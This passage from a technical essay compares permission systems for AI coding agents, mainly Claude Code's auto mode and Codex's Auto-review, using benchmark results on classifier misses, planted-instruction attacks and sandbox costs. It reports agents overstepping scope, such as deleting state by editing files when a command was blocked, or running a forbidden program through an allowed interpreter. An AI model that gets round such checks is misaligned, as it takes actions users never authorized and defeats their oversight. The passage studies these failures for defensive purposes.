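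| AgentGuard | no proved guarantee | users and the agent's software | not reported |

The task figures for CaMeL and FIDES come from different models and policies, so they don't show which system is more efficient.

### Correct labels and a harmful request

A policy can permit harmful requests even when its labels are correct and its rules have been proved sound. Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, on a language whose information-flow rules they had proved sound. In 1,296 runs under attack, two attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request.

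Randori normally treats files as untrusted, but it can make an exception when the user's task requires one. In one attack, a false bill came from the same file as a genuine one, went to the same tool and relied on the same exception. The labels alone couldn't distinguish the two bills, though a rule listing approved payees could. Without exceptions, Randori blocked the attack but also couldn't pay genuine bills that came from untrusted files. The CaMeL paper places the same kind of attack outside the system's scope.

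CSAgent, a system by Gong and colleagues, applies different rules to the same action depending on the user's intent. If the user asks to delete a specific file, the system might check the file's path, while for a general cleanup it might check that a backup exists. Developers can review these rules in advance. CSAgent is meant to guard against the model's own errors as well as attacks. In tests, it blocked more than 99.36% of attacks, added 6.83% to the running time and reduced task completion by 9.33%.

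But a language model has to infer the intent from the user's request. That model is a learned classifier that chooses between prepared policies, so the bound for switching applies. If Joe asks the agent to undo its own changes and the model classifies this as a request to restore the whole folder, CSAgent will enforce the rules for restoring the folder, which may permit the agent to overwrite Ana's work.

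## What tests of coding agents show

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can both let a model approve or deny an agent's actions in place of the user. They differ in what limits the agent if the model wrongly approves an action. Codex runs the agent in a sandbox, where the operating system restricts its access to files, the network and system calls. The model judges only requests to act outside the sandbox. In Claude Code's auto mode, the model judges most of the risky actions, and a sandbox is a separate option.

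### How auto mode decides

Suppose Joe asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches", meaning outdated lines of work on the company's code, and the agent proposes a command that deletes them from the shared server. Claude Code applies its fixed permission rules first. According to Anthropic, a rule that denies the command blocks it before the classifier runs, and a rule that requires confirmation still prompts Joe. Rules that allow narrow commands, such as running a code formatter, also apply, but auto mode ignores any rule that would allow arbitrary code, such as one that allows every Python command. No rule covers this deletion, so it goes to the two-stage classifier described in the first section.

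The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into approving something, and the output because attackers can plant instructions there. A separate check scans the output for such instructions and warns the agent. Without the explanations and output, the classifier can't tell whose job it is if the agent cancels "job abc123". Anthropic has since given it a few more facts, such as whether an upload is going to a public repository and whether a command might discard uncommitted work.

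Joe never said that the agent could delete shared branches, so the classifier should deny the command. The agent then receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route, not work around the block. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking Joe for approval, or stops if it is running unattended.

In Claude Code, errors lead to a denial or a prompt to the user. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code blocks an action when its classifier returns no verdict. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, the session starts in manual mode if auto mode isn't available. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) states that auto mode is the default on every plan from version 2.1.283, and that a project's own settings file can't turn it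 on.

### How Auto-review decides

Codex's sandbox lets the agent write only in its workspace and temporary folders, and gives it no network access by default. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists some folders inside the workspace that stay read-only, including the one that holds Codex's configuration. Commands that stay within these limits run without review.

Suppose the agent needs to download a software package. The sandbox blocks the connection, so the agent requests an escalation. A second model, the reviewer, receives the user's messages, the agent's visible messages and tool calls, and the results of those calls. It can also run read-only checks, though OpenAI notes that it rarely does. The reviewer rates how risky the action is and how clearly the user authorized it. Codex always denies critical-risk actions. It permits high-risk actions only if they are sufficiently authorized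 and no rule forbids them. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the reviewer's instructions allow them.

An approved command runs outside the sandbox, so in the worst case Codex can do everything the sandbox permits plus everything eligible for escalation. Shell commands are eligible, which makes this range very wide unless an administrator narrows it. Running all of Codex in a suitable SELinux domain would limit even approved commands to what that domain permits.

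Codex denies the action if it can't start the review or read the reviewer's answer. If the review takes too long, the action doesn't run either, but Codex tells the agent that a timeout doesn't prove the action is unsafe. Three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end the agent's current turn. A user can approve one retry of a denied action, and the reviewer then sees that approval when it judges the action again.

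| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What the model judges | shell commands, web requests, external tools, edits outside the project | escalations, and external tools that need approval |
| Tool output | withheld from the model | included |
| No verdict | the action doesn't run | the action doesn't run |
| Repeated denials | manual approval after 3 in a row or 20 in total | the turn ends after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
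| Where an approved command runs | on the user's machine, with no sandbox unless the user adds one | outside the sandbox |

### Tests that the developers ran or paid for

The figures in the first section come from Anthropic's own March 2026 tests, in which the classifier wrongly denied 0.4% of 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees and wrongly permitted 17% of 52 overreaching actions. The 95% confidence interval for the 17% is roughly 9% to 30%. The classifier also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

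In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

In August, Anthropic published a comparison of auto mode with human testers. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and didn't tell them what it was measuring. Partway through each coding session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

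The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than Joe would. The commands were also easier to recognize as dangerous than an agent's plausible overreach. The 89% therefore doesn't replace the 83% that auto mode caught in March. The comparison also didn't measure false denies.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users had chosen their own mode, so part of the difference may come from who uses each mode and for what.

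Anthropic arranged for two outside companies to test auto mode. Apollo Research, a safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about its surroundings. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios with planted instructions ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without auto mode, so there were almost no successful attacks for the classifier to prevent.

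The same test is more informative about Codex. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, a reduction of about 69%. Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model and used its own browser tool, which lacked the protections in either company's browser extension.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for a representative 10,000 actions from its own staff's use of Codex. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them, and the automatic reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

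These figures show that Auto-review rarely interrupts anyone, but not how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. To measure misses, Trębacz and colleagues used artificial cases. The reviewer denied 90.3% of actions by an overeager agent that would have leaked data, weakened security or done something irreversible. It denied 99.3% of attacks that used planted instructions to try to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate fell to 90.2% when attacks aimed at deleting or altering data were included, though Trębacz and colleagues considered most of the additional misses not serious.

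### Expected misses per 10,000 actions

The two sets of OpenAI figures can be combined to estimate how many dangerous actions get through. Let $N$ be the number of actions, $e$ the share that are escalations, $d$ the share of escalations that are dangerous, and $m$ the reviewer's miss rate. The expected number of misses is

$$M = N \cdot e \cdot d \cdot m$$

If 1% of escalations are dangerous, then 10,000 actions include 7.2 dangerous escalations. At a miss rate of 9.7%,

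$$M = 10{,}000 \times 0.072 \times 0.01 \times 0.097 \approx 0.70$$

A company whose agents take a million actions a week would expect about 70 misses a week, all of them running outside the sandbox.

The 1% is an assumption, but it is roughly consistent with the seven denials OpenAI saw. A reviewer that catches 90.3% of 7.2 dangerous escalations would deny 6.5 of them, which is nearly all seven denials. At that detection rate, a share much above 1% would have produced more denials.

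However, the detection rate comes from artificial cases. If the reviewer missed 93% of real dangerous escalations, seven correct denials would imply that it had approved about 93 others. Seven denials could occur at either detection rate, so OpenAI would have to check a sample of the approvals to see which rate is closer to the real one.

The calculation also leaves out the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox. The reviewer didn't judge any of these, so it would not have stopped one that overwrote a day of Ana's work.

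### When the user's request is ambiguous

A test of Codex on deliberately ambiguous tasks found a miss rate of 93%. The tasks come from AmPermBench, which Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built for the first independent test of auto mode, reported in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. Its 128 requests cover routine operations work such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files. Each request has a clear goal but leaves open which objects the agent may touch or how much risk it may take.

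Across 253 actions that changed something, auto mode missed 81.0% of those that went beyond the permitted targets. One reason was that 36.8% of the 253 actions never reached the classifier because they were edits to files inside the project. When the usual command for deleting old files wasn't available, agents got the same effect by editing the files that recorded the system's state. Auto mode's miss rate on those cleanup tasks was 92.9%. A mechanism can't guarantee anything about the accesses it doesn't check, however good its classifier is.

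Second, the classifier missed 70.3% of the out-of-scope actions it judged, and it blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones. Ji and colleagues stress that these rates don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they chose unusually ambiguous tasks.

In November 2026, Yang and colleagues repeated the tasks with newer versions of Claude Code and Codex and with Qwen Code, another coding agent. They then added a sentence to each request that stated the permitted scope, and had each product's classifier judge the same actions again:

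| Agent | Out-of-scope actions permitted | Authorized actions denied | Out-of-scope permitted, scope stated | Authorized denied, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% of 24 | 37% | 8% | 2% |
| Codex | 93% of 84 | 10% | 20–26% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% of 35 | 31% | 20% | 2% |

Each classifier judged its own agent's actions, so the percentages can't be used to rank the classifiers. Yang and colleagues also had Codex review commands inside the sandbox, not only escalations. With the original requests, they found no statistically significant evidence that any classifier could distinguish permitted actions from out-of-scope ones. The verdicts also varied between runs, whereas an SELinux policy would have given the same results each time. Claude Code's classifier missed 13 of its 24 out-of-scope actions the first time, then 10 and 16 when it judged the same actions twice more.

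Missing information was the main cause of the out-of-scope actions. Of the 143 actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool's output. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files but didn't say that it should delete only the user's own. No classifier could reliably infer that rule from the request.

Using a more capable model as the reviewer didn't help. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused to answer in the second stage and Claude Code treats a refusal as a denial. Failing closed in this way also blocked more than half of a different set of 224 harmless actions, where false denials rose from 23 to 134.

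Once the scope was explicit, detection depended heavily on the information each classifier received. A command to cancel a job often contains only a number, while the owner's name appears in the output of an earlier command. In a common test procedure with nine models, classifiers that were given the scope but not that output missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations. Adding the output reduced this to 4%. Anthropic's decision to withhold tool output protects the classifier from planted instructions but also hides facts it sometimes needs. A trusted program could look up the owner and pass only that field to the classifier, with much less risk.

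Codex's reviewer sometimes approved actions that it had rated as poorly authorized. In one run with the scope stated, it gave that rating to 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions. It blocked all 46 of those that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually because the damage looked small or reversible.

Most of the stated rules concerned the target's owner, component or environment, such as "development only, owned by Alex". A fixed policy can often check these properties. For example, a login key that works only on Alex's objects in the development environment would block actions on anything else without a classifier, but somebody would have to set it up first.

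Telling the agents what was in scope also changed what they attempted. In 384 reruns with this information, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action. However, the scope statements came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct. Nobody was attacking the agents in these reruns, either.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compared a one-page file of written rules with a filter that blocked forbidden requests to a simulated service. Agents attempted something forbidden in 3 of 45 steps without the rules file and 2 of 45 with it, and the filter stopped all 11 of their forbidden requests. Without the filter, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs. Those seven runs had a neutral file in place of the rules, so the study can't show whether the rules file alone would have prevented those requests.

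### Attacks under enforced limits

*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the security settings in six coding products stop attacks. The 2,500 trials covered 23 tasks and used GLM-5.2 as the agent in every product. Each task contained a legitimate request and material planted to make the agent do something harmful. Programs outside the agent's control then checked which parts of the task and the attack had succeeded.

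| Setting turned on | Attack checks that succeeded, off and on | Task checks that succeeded, off and on |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | 57.1% and 0.8% | 90.9% and 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% and 0.8% | 69.8% and 35.8% |
| List of allowed commands | 98.1% and 50.0% | 99.2% and 97.7% |
| List of blocked commands | 41.7% and 1.3% | 94.6% and 99.8% |

Network isolation nearly eliminated the attacks on its two tasks but reduced task success by 24.5 percentage points. Of the 162 additional task checks that failed, 161 involved a network connection, and the agents' local code worked about as well as before. In one task, the agent had to install packages from a registry, and the installation secretly sent data to an attacker. Blocking the network stopped both the leak and the installation because they used the same permission.

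The list of allowed commands had little downside but stopped only about half of the attacks. In one trial, Qwen Code refused to run an unauthorized checking program directly, then ran it through Python, which was on the list. Blocking particular commands worked much better in these tests and even raised task success, since some attacks had spoiled the agent's reports. A list of blocked commands covers only the dangers its author anticipated, so these tests can't show how well it would work against an attacker who looked for a different command.

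The same kind of setting can also be much more effective in one product than in another. Limiting the files that an agent could change reduced attack success from 100% to 0% in Codex, where the operating system's sandbox enforces the limit. In Claude Code, the corresponding setting left attack success at 97.5%. Administrators therefore have to test what a setting blocks instead of relying on its name.

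Zhu and colleagues also compared automatic approval of every request with approval by a classifier, the model Qwen3.8-27B. The classifier reduced attack success from 95.6% to 29.2%, but also reduced task success from 95.4% to 77.1%. With the same model reviewing requests, attack success ranged from 0% in Qwen Code to 81.7% in Codex, perhaps partly because the products send different requests for approval. The tasks were different from those used to test network isolation, so the results don't show which defense is stronger.

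### What an enforced policy costs

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured only how much enforcement hinders agents' work. The researchers' company, Accomplish AI, ran and funded the study. Twelve coding agents attempted the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 under three levels of restriction. They had full administrator access at the first level and ran as ordinary users at the second. At the strictest level, they could also reach only a fixed list of developer websites and write to only a few folders. Linux enforced these limits through read-only file systems, a network proxy and reduced privileges rather than SELinux, but the denials were fixed, as they are under SELinux.

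Every agent succeeded less often and cost more to run under the strictest policy. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7.1 percentage points, but its cost rose by 167.3%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 points, and its cost rose by 21.4%. A company that chose an agent by its unrestricted score could therefore choose the wrong one for its policy.

Seven of the 89 tasks became impossible because they required something the policy forbids. On the other 82, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. The agents rarely gave up early. In about 59% of the additional failures, the agent ran out of time, and in 37% it produced a wrong solution.

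Davidovich and colleagues read 200 restricted runs on two tasks to see where the extra cost came from. In almost all of them, the agent had built a substitute for whatever the policy blocked, for example by compiling its tools from source code. The median cost of a run roughly tripled. Such persistence wastes money under a fixed policy but can't expand what the policy permits. A classifier, however, might wrongly permit an action on any new attempt, which is a good reason for the limits on repeated denials in Claude Code and Codex.

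An administrator can predict much of this drop in agents' success. Davidovich and colleagues ran the benchmark's own solutions under the strictest policy before testing any agent. The agents' success barely changed on the 50 tasks whose solution still worked, from 73.8% to 71.8%, but fell from 70.3% to 54.5% on the 32 that needed a new solution. A company could run its usual builds and tests under a proposed policy and add rules allowing the legitimate steps that fail.

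The losses are smaller than the 24.5 points in HarnessSecurity-Bench, probably because the policy allowed 205 developer domains instead of cutting off the network, and because Zhu and colleagues chose tasks that needed a connection. But an attacker could also send data to the allowed domains, and Davidovich and colleagues didn't test whether their policy stops attacks.

### Friction and loosened rules

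Restrictions protect users only if they leave them on. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. Most prompts are for harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, and the paid testers' attention declined. Both findings suggest that many people stop reading the prompts.

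Other users remove the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. OpenAI found that a "sizable minority" of its internal users allowed every command beginning with `python`. One configuration file always allowed a command that starts a second copy of Codex with no sandbox and no approvals.

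The best argument for classifiers is that even one that misses 17% of overreaching actions is much better than switching off every check, though it guarantees nothing. A classifier can also help keep a fixed boundary in place. With Auto-review, the sandbox still applies to the 93% of actions that can run inside it, and Joe has less reason to switch to full access because of the other 7%.

The argument for auto mode is weaker for people who read their prompts. In the August test, auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands, while the testers missed 86.4%. Joe's agent could therefore attempt almost eight times as many dangerous commands in auto mode before more got through than with a typical tester reviewing them. Auto mode could let fewer through even in the longer unattended sessions it encourages. But if Joe would have caught 95% himself, auto mode more than doubles the misses even if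 his agent attempts no extra dangerous commands. Anthropic accepts this and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The figures on loosened rules also come from settings that users can change. Under mandatory access control, a user who is tired of prompts can't waive the policy. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for the company's own staff. Administrators require the sandbox, and employees can't select full access. Narrow rules let common read-only commands run outside the sandbox without review, and Auto-review handles the remaining escalations.

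Mandatory rules shift the friction to the administrator, who hears about every blocked build and may respond by making the whole domain permissive. When too many ordinary actions need review, OpenAI advises changing the boundary, for example by adding a folder the agent regularly uses, rather than teaching the reviewer to approve those actions. Adding a folder permits more actions, so the administrator should add only that folder, not the whole disk.
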